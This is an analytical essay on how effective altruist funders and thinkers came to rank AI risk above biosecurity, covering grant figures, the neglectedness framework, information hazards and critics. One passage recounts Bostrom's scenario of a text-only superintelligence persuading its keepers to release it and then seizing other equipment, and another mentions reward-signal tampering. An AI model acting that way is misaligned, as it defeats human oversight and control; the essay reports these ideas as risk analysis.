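An extra $1 million increases the resources of a $10 million field by 10 percent, but of a $1 billion field by only 0.1 percent. This matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns probably diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of resources solves about the same amount of the problem, even though the second doubling costs twice as much as the first.

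In this invented example, a smaller risk with little funding beats a larger one with a lot:

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 3% | 1% |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the problem that doubled spending would solve | 1% | 1% |
| Reduction in risk from doubling | 0.03 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
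| Reduction in risk per extra $1 million | 0.00003 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |

The larger risk is three times as likely to end humanity, but it already gets 100 times as much money, so the next $1 million does about 33 times as much good if spent on the smaller risk. This result depends heavily on the third row. If doubling the smaller field's budget would solve only 0.03 percent of the problem instead of 1 percent, the advantage disappears.

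Critics have attacked the formula itself. *Against neglectedness*, a forum post, points out that the middle terms cancel, leaving only the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know in the first place. It also objects that solvability is undefined for a problem nobody works on, because any spending would be an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours intends the terms to cancel, since it splits the question to make each part easier to estimate. It avoids the undefined case by assuming that almost any problem already receives at least $1 million.

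A more practical weakness is that people very rarely put numbers into the framework, even though they treat it as mathematics, as the blog post *Effective Altruism* observes. The framework's effect on donors therefore has to be traced through their stated reasons.

### Why biosecurity came first in 2014

In June 2014 Open Philanthropy was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was choosing which catastrophic risks to work on. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger put biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) second and AI third.

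If neglectedness had decided which problem came first, the order should have been different. Berger reported that the US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the whole field of AI safety spent only about $9 million even in 2017. On those figures, biosecurity had more than 500 times as much money. If both problems were equally solvable, an extra dollar would have done more good in AI safety even if AI were only a hundredth as likely as pathogens to cause extinction.

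Berger distinguished government money from charitable money. He knew of only one US foundation then working on biosecurity, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, and its program was small. Apart from nuclear weapons and climate change, he knew of no global catastrophic risk that received even $10 million a year from philanthropists. By this measure, biosecurity and AI were both neglected. Government spending could be an advantage, because a small grant might influence how officials used a much larger budget. Biosecurity also covered both a credible present danger, natural pandemics, and a more speculative one from new biotechnology.

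Berger ranked AI lower because most AI researchers did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. Holden Karnofsky, who had cofounded GiveWell, disagreed in a note on the same post. He thought the stakes justified work on AI even if the work had only a small chance of helping. He guessed that so few people worked on the problem because nobody had looked into it properly, rather than because they had good reason to think it could wait.

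In an early 2015 update, Open Philanthropy kept biosecurity as the top priority. It called biosecurity the most threatening risk on its list, with the possible exception of AI, and made hiring a specialist its main goal. Governments already spent a lot on biosecurity, but Open Philanthropy saw many ways to improve their preparations and little charitable funding for that work.

In the same update, Open Philanthropy was unsure whether AI was still neglected. The Puerto Rico conference had convinced it that many experts took the danger seriously. But the field was so small that Elon Musk's gift could change how neglected AI was, so Open Philanthropy decided to wait and see what his money would pay for. At this point, reasoning about neglected problems was delaying its move into AI.

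### Karnofsky's case for AI in 2016

A year later Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky described a bigger "bet" on AI than on any of its other causes that year. The bet was mainly senior staff time rather than money. Staff time was scarcer than money, and few projects were ready to fund.

Karnofsky argued that AI was extremely important because of the prospect of "transformative AI". A companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), defined this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were so high that even a small chance mattered a great deal.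 He could think of no other development that was as likely to be as transformative in that period and whose best and worst outcomes were so far apart.

Karnofsky also considered the risks of AI highly neglected. Many people worked on AI, but few tried to reduce its risks, and most of the organizations that did were connected to effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Musk, the one other large private donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. Karnofsky did not cite the billions that governments spent on biology as evidence that AI risk was neglected.

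Karnofsky's view of tractability had changed most. He wrote that he had long thought AI risk important and neglected, but had doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so early. He changed his mind for two reasons. If transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, research on current methods was more likely to apply to it. Technical advisers had also shown him specific problems that people could start on, such as how to design a system that learns from rewards so that it doesn't tamper with its reward signal.

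AI was neglected both before and after Karnofsky changed his mind, so its neglect can't explain the change. Neglect was a condition AI had to meet, and his new reasons were a forecast that advanced AI would arrive sooner and a list of things to do about it.

Karnofsky openly doubted parts of this case. He worried that effective altruists and close advisers had created an "echo chamber", and that AI companies might eventually do all the useful safety work themselves. His colleagues spoke confidentially with 25 AI researchers and found fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but several prominent researchers they suspected of skepticism declined to talk. He explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to individual leaders' judgment when choosing causes. A different leader could have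 applied the same formula carefully and reasonably kept biosecurity first.

The first grants were small. Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to AI risk by October 2016, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of that, $5.5 million went to a new center under Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

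### What happened to the grants

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. The table combines Coefficient Giving's own totals with outside estimates. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
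| 2017 | About $9 million | – | The whole field |
| 2017–19, yearly average | $40 million | $41 million | Effective altruist donors |
| 2023 | $46 million | – | Open Philanthropy, outside estimate |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | Open Philanthropy, own total |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | Coefficient Giving, own total |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by early September | Coefficient Giving, own total |

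The averages for 2017–19 come from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which calls them extremely rough. The last three rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

The way grants were counted partly explains two of the jumps in the AI column. Open Philanthropy often paid for several years of work with one grant, so a single year can look unusually high or low. This may help explain why the 2017–19 average is so far above the 2017 estimate. The 2023 figure covers only public grants for research on the risks of advanced AI, while the funder's own totals also include security and efforts to bring more people into the field, so AI grants probably did not more than triple in 2024.

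Biosecurity may have lost some money between the late 2010s and 2024. The figures fall from $41 million to $30 million a year, but the first is an average for all effective altruist donors and the second is one funder's total for a single year. Even if the whole drop is real, $11 million a year could pay for less than a tenth of the increase in AI grants. In a comment on his 2025 forum post *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco compared Open Philanthropy's public grants over about five years. He found more money for AI and about the same for other work on the long-term future, and concluded that the growth in AI grants was either new money or had come at the expense of causes unrelated to the long-term future. The public database is incomplete, and another commenter noted that it might be missing half of the 2025 grants for catastrophic risks.

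Since 2024 the two fields have grown at similar rates. Both slightly more than doubled in 2025, and biosecurity grew a little faster. Early in 2026 the biosecurity team expected to give more than $100 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. By September it had given more than $150 million, a pace that would bring the year's total to about $225 million.

Biosecurity's share of the combined money fell from about half in 2017–19 to 15 percent in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025. AI received most of the growth in funding but did not take biosecurity's existing budget. Nobody can know how much of that growth biosecurity would have received without AI as an option. By 2026 money was probably not what held biosecurity back, since Coefficient Giving described staff time as the main limit on what it could do. Karnofsky had moved senior staff time toward AI in 2016.

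People shifted toward AI before funding did. In 2019, when AI safety and biosecurity received almost equal funding, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 430 of the most committed effective altruists worked on AI and 96 on biosecurity.

The reasons people gave for favoring AI mostly concerned scale. A critical forum post, *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, quotes 80,000 Hours as saying it rated biological risks as less pressing mainly because they were less likely to be existential. Coefficient Giving likewise said its AI grants in 2026 were urgent mainly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years. It also expected new donors and wanted organizations to be ready to use their money. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff partly credit the field's rise to its close relationship with major donors, which is largely unrelated to any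 of the three factors.

### What COVID-19 changed

A pandemic that killed millions of people might have been expected to put biosecurity back in first place. It had surprisingly little effect on what leading effective altruists wanted. At a meeting in 2020, the pandemic's first year, they said how they would ideally divide the movement's money and labor. 80,000 Hours compared their answers with its estimate of the actual division in 2019:

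| | Actual share, 2019 | Ideal share, 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 13% | 28% |
| Biosecurity | 8% | 9% |
| Global poverty | 30% | 9% |

The leaders wanted to double AI's share and leave biosecurity's almost unchanged. Most of the increase would have come out of the share for global poverty. Leaders surveyed in 2019, before the pandemic, gave very similar answers. However, the 2020 meeting had more people from organizations that focus on the long-term future, who tend to favor AI, and their presence could have hidden a modest rise in support for biosecurity.

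Grants show no lasting increase by 2024 either. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $30 million to biosecurity that year, no more than before the pandemic, though it may have given more in between. When its grants rose in 2025 and 2026, it emphasized two new dangers, mirror bacteria and viruses engineered with AI tools. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognize them.

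The framework may explain why COVID-19 mattered so little. The pandemic was strong evidence that governments were badly prepared, but almost everyone survived, so it provided little evidence about the risk of extinction. A large outbreak can also make biosecurity less neglected by attracting other donors. In 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, Open Philanthropy could not predict whether the attention would bring much new money, but it thought other funders would probably still leave most of the promising opportunities unfunded.

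### Were extinction-level pathogens just as neglected?

The US government spent $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but most health and biodefense programs do not aim to stop a pathogen that could kill everyone, so the total overstates how crowded that work is. In *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, the organizers of a training program argue that the worst biological dangers come mostly from engineering. They want several layers of defense in case prevention fails, and they call this work severely neglected. They had an interest in calling it neglected because they were recruiting for the field, but Open Philanthropy had also found little charitable money there in 2014.

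Public health spending still helps somewhat against engineered diseases, since vaccine factories and outbreak detection systems are useful against both natural and engineered ones. 80,000 Hours calls this "indirect effort" and usually leaves it out of its measure of neglectedness. It accounts for this effort under solvability instead, because other people may already have tried the easiest ideas. A donor who uses the $5 billion to rate biosecurity as less neglected, and also lowers its solvability because of that spending, counts it twice.

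Anyone who counts hospital budgets as biosecurity spending should also count what companies spend on making their AI products reliable as AI safety spending, since some of that work may also make more powerful systems safer. 80,000 Hours also warns that a narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, so it is misleading to compare "misaligned superintelligence" with "infectious disease" rather than with "pathogens that could cause extinction". In the late 2010s, effective altruists were giving almost the same amount to AI safety and biosecurity. By that measure, neglectedness gave AI no advantage, and the case for AI depended on scale and solvability.

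### Does the formula now favor biology?

AI safety has become much less neglected than it was in 2016. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list compiled in 2026, gives rough figures for 11 funders, which together gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to direct $350 million, up from $60 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was expected to give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025. Part of its program is for biosecurity, so the list does not fully separate the two fields.

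A rough calculation suggests that whether an extra dollar did more good in AI or biosecurity depends on whose estimates of risk the donor trusts. In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on AI as on biosecurity. The calculation assumes that its grants are a fair guide to total resources, and that doubling the money would solve the same share of each problem. Toby Ord put the risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics, which would make the extra dollar about 1.8 times as valuable in biosecurity. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament rated AI 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, which would make the dollar about seven times as valuable in AI.

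Several considerations favor AI more than this calculation does. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important problems with AI, far fewer than work on climate change. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to carry them out, which suggests that the best opportunities are not yet exhausted. A donor who expects transformative AI within a few years also cannot wait until the field is less crowded. But some biological work is urgent too, because AI may soon help people design pathogens.

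### When neglect is a warning

80,000 Hours accepts that a problem may be neglected because it is hopeless, and says that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for staying away. Its example is aging, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists believe it is too hard. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* similarly describes an almost complete lack of funding as a possible sign of both great promise and great uncertainty.

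AI risk may have been neglected for a bad reason. Most of the people extinction would harm have not been born and cannot vote or buy anything, so governments and companies have little incentive to protect them. But this applies equally to engineered pathogens, so it suggests that both might deserve more money without favoring either. AI risk may also have been neglected for a good reason, that nobody could usefully study machines that did not exist. Karnofsky took that objection seriously for years, and he dropped it because of specific research problems, not because the field was neglected.

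Nanotechnology is the clearest evidence that neglect was not enough to attract donors. Molecular manufacturing received very little money, but Open Philanthropy investigated its risks and did not make them a priority. The experts it interviewed expected the danger to be noticeable in advance, so there was little reason to fund defenses yet.

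## Did silence about biological dangers make them look smaller?

Silence probably made engineered pathogens look less dangerous to some newcomers, but it does not explain why AI ranks above them. Biosecurity specialists often decline to describe the attacks that worry them most, in case the description helps someone carry one out. People who fear superintelligence have published their scenarios for decades. Someone who relies on public writings may therefore see the whole argument about AI but only part of the argument about pathogens. But Toby Ord, who worked at the same Oxford institute as several of these specialists, also ranked AI well above pathogens.

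### True information that causes harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. He called detailed instructions, such as the blueprint of a bomb, a data hazard. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because the idea may be all that a skilled person lacks, and proof that something is possible may encourage others to try it. An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. An attacker must find a good way to do harm among countless options, and defenders who publicly discuss their greatest weakness help him find one.

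*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier warnings that backfired in this way. When governments renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that the Western powers thought such warfare useful and started its own program. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one too.

Bostrom's list of hazards also included superintelligence. He described how such a machine, even if it could only exchange text with its keepers, might persuade them to let it out, then take control of other equipment. He could safely publish this because no reader had a superintelligence to try it with. A finding about a pathogen, however, can immediately help an attacker who has the skill and equipment to use it.

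People who worry about superintelligence mainly fear that well-meaning developers will make a mistake, and the obvious way to prevent that is to warn the developers. But the worst biological attacks would be deliberate, and a public warning about them reaches attackers as well as defenders.

AI has information hazards too. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish discussed information hazards on the Effective Altruism Forum around 2019, while organizing a biosecurity conference. They thought fears about the pace of AI investment were the best example of the harm too much attention can do. But in the 2000s, people could discuss what a superintelligence might want without revealing how to build one.

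### Mousepox and bird flu

Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus deadlier, and their decision to publish the work in 2001 became a test case for openness about biological dangers. Some readers feared that the finding would help someone make a worse human disease. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise unknowingly make the same mistake. Another Australian team thought the result was predictable and that the researchers should never have attempted the experiment. Others found the paper useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs.

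Lewis and colleagues also mention stories about researchers who got alarming results, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If those stories are true, the public record is missing some of the evidence that biology is dangerous.

The dispute over bird flu began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his laboratory had made the H5N1 virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, got a similar result with a different experiment. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus did not spread reliably from person to person. A US advisory board recommended against publishing either team's paper in full, and researchers paused work of this kind. The board reversed its advice in 2012, and both papers appeared that year.

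Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Opponents replied that the scientists were creating the danger they claimed to study, and that publishing the details would make it much easier for an attacker to repeat their work. By then secrecy could protect only the details, because Fouchier had already announced that the work could be done and months of argument had made that widely known.

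### The least cautious person decides

A scientist who keeps a dangerous result private cannot stop a colleague from publishing it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied groups whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each release a piece of information. The unilateralist's curse is that the member who most overestimates the benefits may release it even if most members correctly judge that doing so would cause more harm than good.

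If each of N people independently has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5 percent, the chance rises quickly with the size of the group:

| People who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each person has about a 16 percent chance of error, so with four people the chance that at least one errs is about half. This calculation assumes that people err independently. Scientists with the same training may make the same mistakes, which would weaken the unilateralist's curse.

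The proposed remedy is for people in this position to talk to one another, take a vote, or demand stronger reasons before they act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, mention a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse. They also admit that history may not support their advice, since many advances came from people who defied almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the officials with access to it would probably have voted to keep secret. A later reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that scholars once deferred so much to authority that a little recklessness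 was useful.

The curse also works in reverse. If a single objection can stop a useful warning, the most cautious person decides whether it is issued. When ten people each have a 5 percent chance of objecting wrongly, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. Crawford and colleagues complained of a similar problem among effective altruists. They wrote that a cry of "Info hazard!" could end a discussion, and nobody could explain why, because the reasons might be hazardous too.

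### Who should know what

Lewis and colleagues thought it was a mistake to treat the problem as a choice between openness and secrecy. They recommended that scientists consider the danger before they begin an experiment, because a dispute just before publication draws attention to the result. They said scientists should then ask how much a finding would help attackers and defenders, and release it in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage.

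A finding is most dangerous if it supplies the hardest missing step. The danger also depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably know the easy steps already, so sharing those steps adds little risk. But numerous, unskilled attackers may not have thought of even an obvious idea. By these standards, Lewis and colleagues thought that the mousepox paper needed a stronger justification than most, since the worst outcome could threaten civilization. Bird flu research posed a dilemma because publishing it helps a human attacker, but keeping it secret hides the signs that a wild virus is becoming more dangerous.

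Effective altruists turned such ideas into advice for beginners. In 2024 an introductory course adapted Bakerlee and Alexanian's *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* for its students. Bakerlee and Alexanian admit in the guidance that they too sometimes feel fear and uncertainty about the subject. In a recording listed on Podchaser, Elika Somani advised people to be careful about saying, writing or doing anything in biosecurity, especially if they are junior or have no technical training.

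Specialists disagree about how much caution is right. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 of them, one of whom would disclose threats publicly only when absolutely necessary. Another thought that exciting stories about a plague built in a garage attracted dangerous people, and that a realistic account of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of arrest would put them off. If so, vague public alarm may be the worst policy, because it publicizes the danger without mentioning the obstacles.

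### How silence could lower the ranking

The suspected effect on the ranking of risks has four steps:

1. Specialists publish few concrete scenarios in which a disease ends humanity.
2. Newcomers find the danger unconvincing and choose another problem.
3. With fewer people and less detail, critics catch fewer mistakes and the arguments improve slowly.
4. The public case ends up weaker than the private one, so people who rely on published work rank the danger too low.

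Silence would most weaken the argument that an engineered disease could cause extinction rather than a very bad pandemic. Anyone can read about past pandemics, which most people survived. To show that an engineered disease could be different, a specialist would have to explain how it might reach the survivors, and specialists keep that sort of detail to themselves.

One of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to 80,000 Hours had found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem the field was trying to solve, and thought that secrecy left it with fewer workers and more skeptics. One of the three people who wrote the 2019 forum post added in the comments that effective altruists had cut short several conversations about disease or steered them toward information hazards. The philosopher David Thorstad is the kind of skeptic one would expect such secrecy to produce. He wrote in *Exaggerating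 the risks* (2023) that he had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him what the threat was, so he began instead with other experts' reasons for doubting it.

### Students, donors and forecasters

Silence about biological dangers should affect students more than large donors, because donors can question specialists in private. That fits the late 2010s, when effective altruists gave as much money to biosecurity as to AI safety, but biosecurity had less than a quarter as many of the movement's most committed members.

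In a reply to Crawford and colleagues, Gregory Lewis wrote that information hazards were often not the main reason for discretion. He described biosecurity as a mature field with billions of dollars and many able professionals, where newcomers needed a lot of background knowledge to contribute anything. Lewis had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, but still had much less experience than most people at the expert meetings he attended. He also warned that a clumsy public remark could offend governments and scientists whose support newcomers needed. Somani likewise gave the field's complexity and political sensitivity as the reasons for care.

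On this account, most discussion of biological dangers takes place among health and security professionals, so a quiet forum doesn't mean the subject is going undiscussed. The small number of effective altruists in biosecurity is also partly deliberate. The most cautious of the 80,000 Hours specialists wanted more experts but not a mass movement.

The 2022 forecasting tournament provides a rough test that does not depend on anyone's career. If specialists know of dangers they cannot describe, their estimates should exceed outsiders' by more in biology than in other fields. The table compares median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100.

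| Danger | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Pathogens | 1.01% (all kinds) | 0.01% (engineered only) | About 100 |

The theory predicts a wider gap in biology, and the gap there is more than ten times as wide as the other two. The biologists had little chance to narrow it, because the organizers kept the subject out of the main debates. But only seven biologists answered, and debate might not have narrowed the gap anyway, since it changed hardly anyone's mind about AI.

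Even the experts estimated the risk from AI to be about three times the risk from pathogens, as Ord did. Silence may have widened that gap among people who knew only the published arguments, but it doesn't easily explain why people in a position to hear the unpublished ones also rated AI higher. Despite the silence, Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority among catastrophic risks in 2014 and 2015.

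### Weak arguments can hide too

Secrecy can also make a danger look larger than it is. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from attackers, which also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When some of those laboratories later received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues, who generally favor caution, concluded that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

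Specialists' private accounts of threats could contain similar errors. One specialist told 80,000 Hours that colleagues' accounts of the main threats probably included severe mistakes, but that nobody could identify the mistakes without more information. The specialist also thought that a few people had used worries about information hazards to gain great influence. In 2011, Bostrom had repeated a similar warning from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets, so they naturally see publication as a threat.

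Thorstad suspects that the public case for extinction by disease is as weak as it looks. He examined Ord's reasons for his estimate, which include laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons program and the spread of cheap biotechnology. Most were familiar facts that skeptics also accept. A thousand-page study of gain-of-function research for the US government modeled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk.

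Ord may have had stronger reasons that he chose not to print. Readers can give that possibility some weight, as they would any expert's word, but they cannot tell whether he had them. Critics cannot tell either, and they cannot answer arguments they have not seen, even though effective altruists did not suppress criticism. The EA Forum's *Biorisk skepticism* page gathers posts that question the danger, including Thorstad's.

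### The mirror life warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. They argued that nobody should create such organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe, and released a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell and had stopped.

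This was a specific public argument that a biological danger could be catastrophic worldwide, and outsiders could check it. Skeptics could dispute particular claims instead of guessing what the specialists had in mind. Coefficient Giving later emphasized mirror bacteria when it expanded its biosecurity grants, although a funder with its own specialists may not have needed a public warning.

Publishing the warning about mirror bacteria was safer than usual for several reasons. The scientists thought that the bacteria were at least a decade away and would take large investments to create, so an attacker could not use the report soon. The people closest to making them were legitimate researchers, who had good reason to heed the warning. And because 38 authors had to agree before publication, one person who was too optimistic about the risks of publishing could not make the decision alone.

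Mirror life resembled superintelligence in all these respects, since superintelligence was also a future technology whose builders needed the warning. Publicity can sometimes be right for nearer dangers too. One specialist told 80,000 Hours about deliberately publicizing a biological threat because governments had the means to reduce it but were not paying enough attention. But someone who knew of an attack that a small group could carry out today could not safely publish 300 pages about it.

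## Did the backgrounds of founders and funders decide the order?

The backgrounds of founders and funders helped AI safety grow, but they do not explain why AI came to rank first. Many of the people who feared nanotechnology most around 2000 also worked in computing, and the main donors to AI safety paid for biosecurity too.

The sociological explanation is that people trained in computing found AI the most vivid danger and the easiest one to work on, and that donors who had made their money in computing paid them to work on it. Either part could be true without the other. Programmers might have favored AI whoever paid them, and donors might have chosen, from many worried people, those whose worries they understood. The strongest form of the explanation implies that the order would have been different if the same arguments had reached biologists and people who had made their money in medicine.

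### Who paid

At the start of 2000, before any of the major donors had appeared, Yudkowsky wrote a plan that called for "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", meaning wealthy people who wanted smarter-than-human intelligence to arrive. He meant to aim his full message at internet tycoons and programmers. He thought foundations might pay at first, but he expected Silicon Valley millionaires to become the main source of money. He did not count on small donors, because even charities that seek them typically get 80 percent of their funds from a few large donors. But at the time he wanted the money to build a superintelligence, and he still thought nanotechnology was the most likely thing to wipe out humanity.

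The first large gift came in 2005, when James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books, gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift in the university's history up to then. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that Bostrom learned of Martin's plans to fund research on the future from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and then made his case to the university's fundraising office. A small part of the gift funded the Future of Humanity Institute, enough to employ a few people for three years. The institute spent its early years mainly on human enhancement, so a donor from computing did not at first produce a center for AI risk.

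The backgrounds of the institute's staff support the explanation better than its early research does. Bostrom had studied AI, mathematics and computational neuroscience as well as philosophy. Anders Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, Ord had been a computer scientist, and Drexler was an engineer. But Campos and Schiff report a complaint that only a minority of people at the institute and at Yudkowsky's MIRI had a background in technical AI research, so their ideas might not apply to real systems.

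Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, began supporting Yudkowsky's organization, then called the Singularity Institute, in the winter of 2005–06 by matching donations up to $100,000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he joined its board of advisers that February, and he and his foundation remained important funders until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched donations up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. Several of the larger donors discovered the institute through a Harry Potter story Yudkowsky was publishing online, so the institute may have attracted people who already shared his tastes.

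Thiel also funded the technology that Yudkowsky feared. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind.

Much larger sums came after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk, who made his first fortune in internet companies, gave to Bostrom's institute and paid for the Future of Life Institute's $10 million in research grants in 2015. Dustin Moskovitz gave his Facebook money through Open Philanthropy, which granted Bostrom's institute £13.3 million in 2018, according to a news report quoted by the political scientist Daniel Drezner.

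Holden Karnofsky, who steered much of Moskovitz's money toward AI, had worked in finance rather than computing. In 2011 he discussed the Singularity Institute with Tallinn, a wealthy programmer who supported it. Tallinn's support was evidently not enough to persuade him. In 2012 Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors, and he took several more years to make AI a priority.

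### What the critics claim

Beard and Torres (2024), who are researchers in the field, make the mildest criticism in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. They divide the field's work since 2002 into three waves. The transhumanists who began it worried about anything that could stop humanity from reaching a far better future. Effective altruists then brought in most of the money and many new people. More recently, researchers from fields such as ecology and disaster studies, who do not share a single ethical theory, have looked for weaknesses in whole systems, such as the food supply. Beard and Torres argue that the transhumanists' narrow values limited research to a few risks, mostly from new technology, but that this does not necessarily make the claims false.

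Beard and Torres also describe the philosopher Karin Kuhlemann's distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks. Sexy risks strike suddenly, fit neatly into an existing discipline and appeal to people's pride in human ingenuity. Unsexy ones, such as soil erosion and overfishing, build up slowly and result from ordinary behavior. The distinction may well explain why soil erosion got so little attention, but it does not explain the order of the three technologies, because an engineered plague and a cloud of runaway nanomachines are just as sudden and dramatic as a hostile AI. Beard and Torres also say that biological risks got relatively little attention until effective altruists decided they needed more resources. Effective altruism, the movement with money from computing, therefore raised the standing of biological risks as well as AI.

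Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes a stronger charge in the 2023 working paper *Effective Altruism*, calling the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In Gleiberman's account, some transhumanists realized around 2000 that their open enthusiasm for new technology put people off. One of them, James Hughes, wrote a 2002 strategy paper advising the others to emphasize safety and fairness to win public support. They then presented their program as charity. In 2002 the Singularity Institute was already asking donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. Gleiberman says effective altruists later drew people in with malaria nets and led them on to future generations and AI. Gleiberman adds that the program suits the movement's funders, many of whom had invested in AI, biotechnology or cryptocurrency.

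Hughes's paper shows that some transhumanists thought carefully about how to present themselves, but not that their fears were insincere. Yudkowsky gave up his plan to rush superintelligence and eventually called for a worldwide ban on it, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to promote it. Gleiberman's charge also doesn't explain the order, because transhumanists wanted all three technologies and could have used any of them to show their concern for safety.

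Torres makes a harsher argument with Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks, including transhumanism, extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the values behind the effort to build human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argues that people in this effort use the language of safety to evade accountability. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative and describes the beliefs it covers as only loosely connected.

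Gebru and Torres mainly want to explain why companies are trying to build such machines, not why people fear them more than germs. Their bundle is too broad to explain the change of order, because it includes both the extropians who feared nanotechnology in 1999 and the longtermists who seldom mentioned it in 2020. Sharing the ideology also may not be enough to make someone fear AI, since Torres has written that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, have nearly identical visions of the future.

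In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues call the AI safety community an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They think four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums' debates and takes a job building language models. Money helped the community grow, including grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022. In a summary for a seminar at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, Ahmed adds that members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organizations, which keeps their ideas in public debate.

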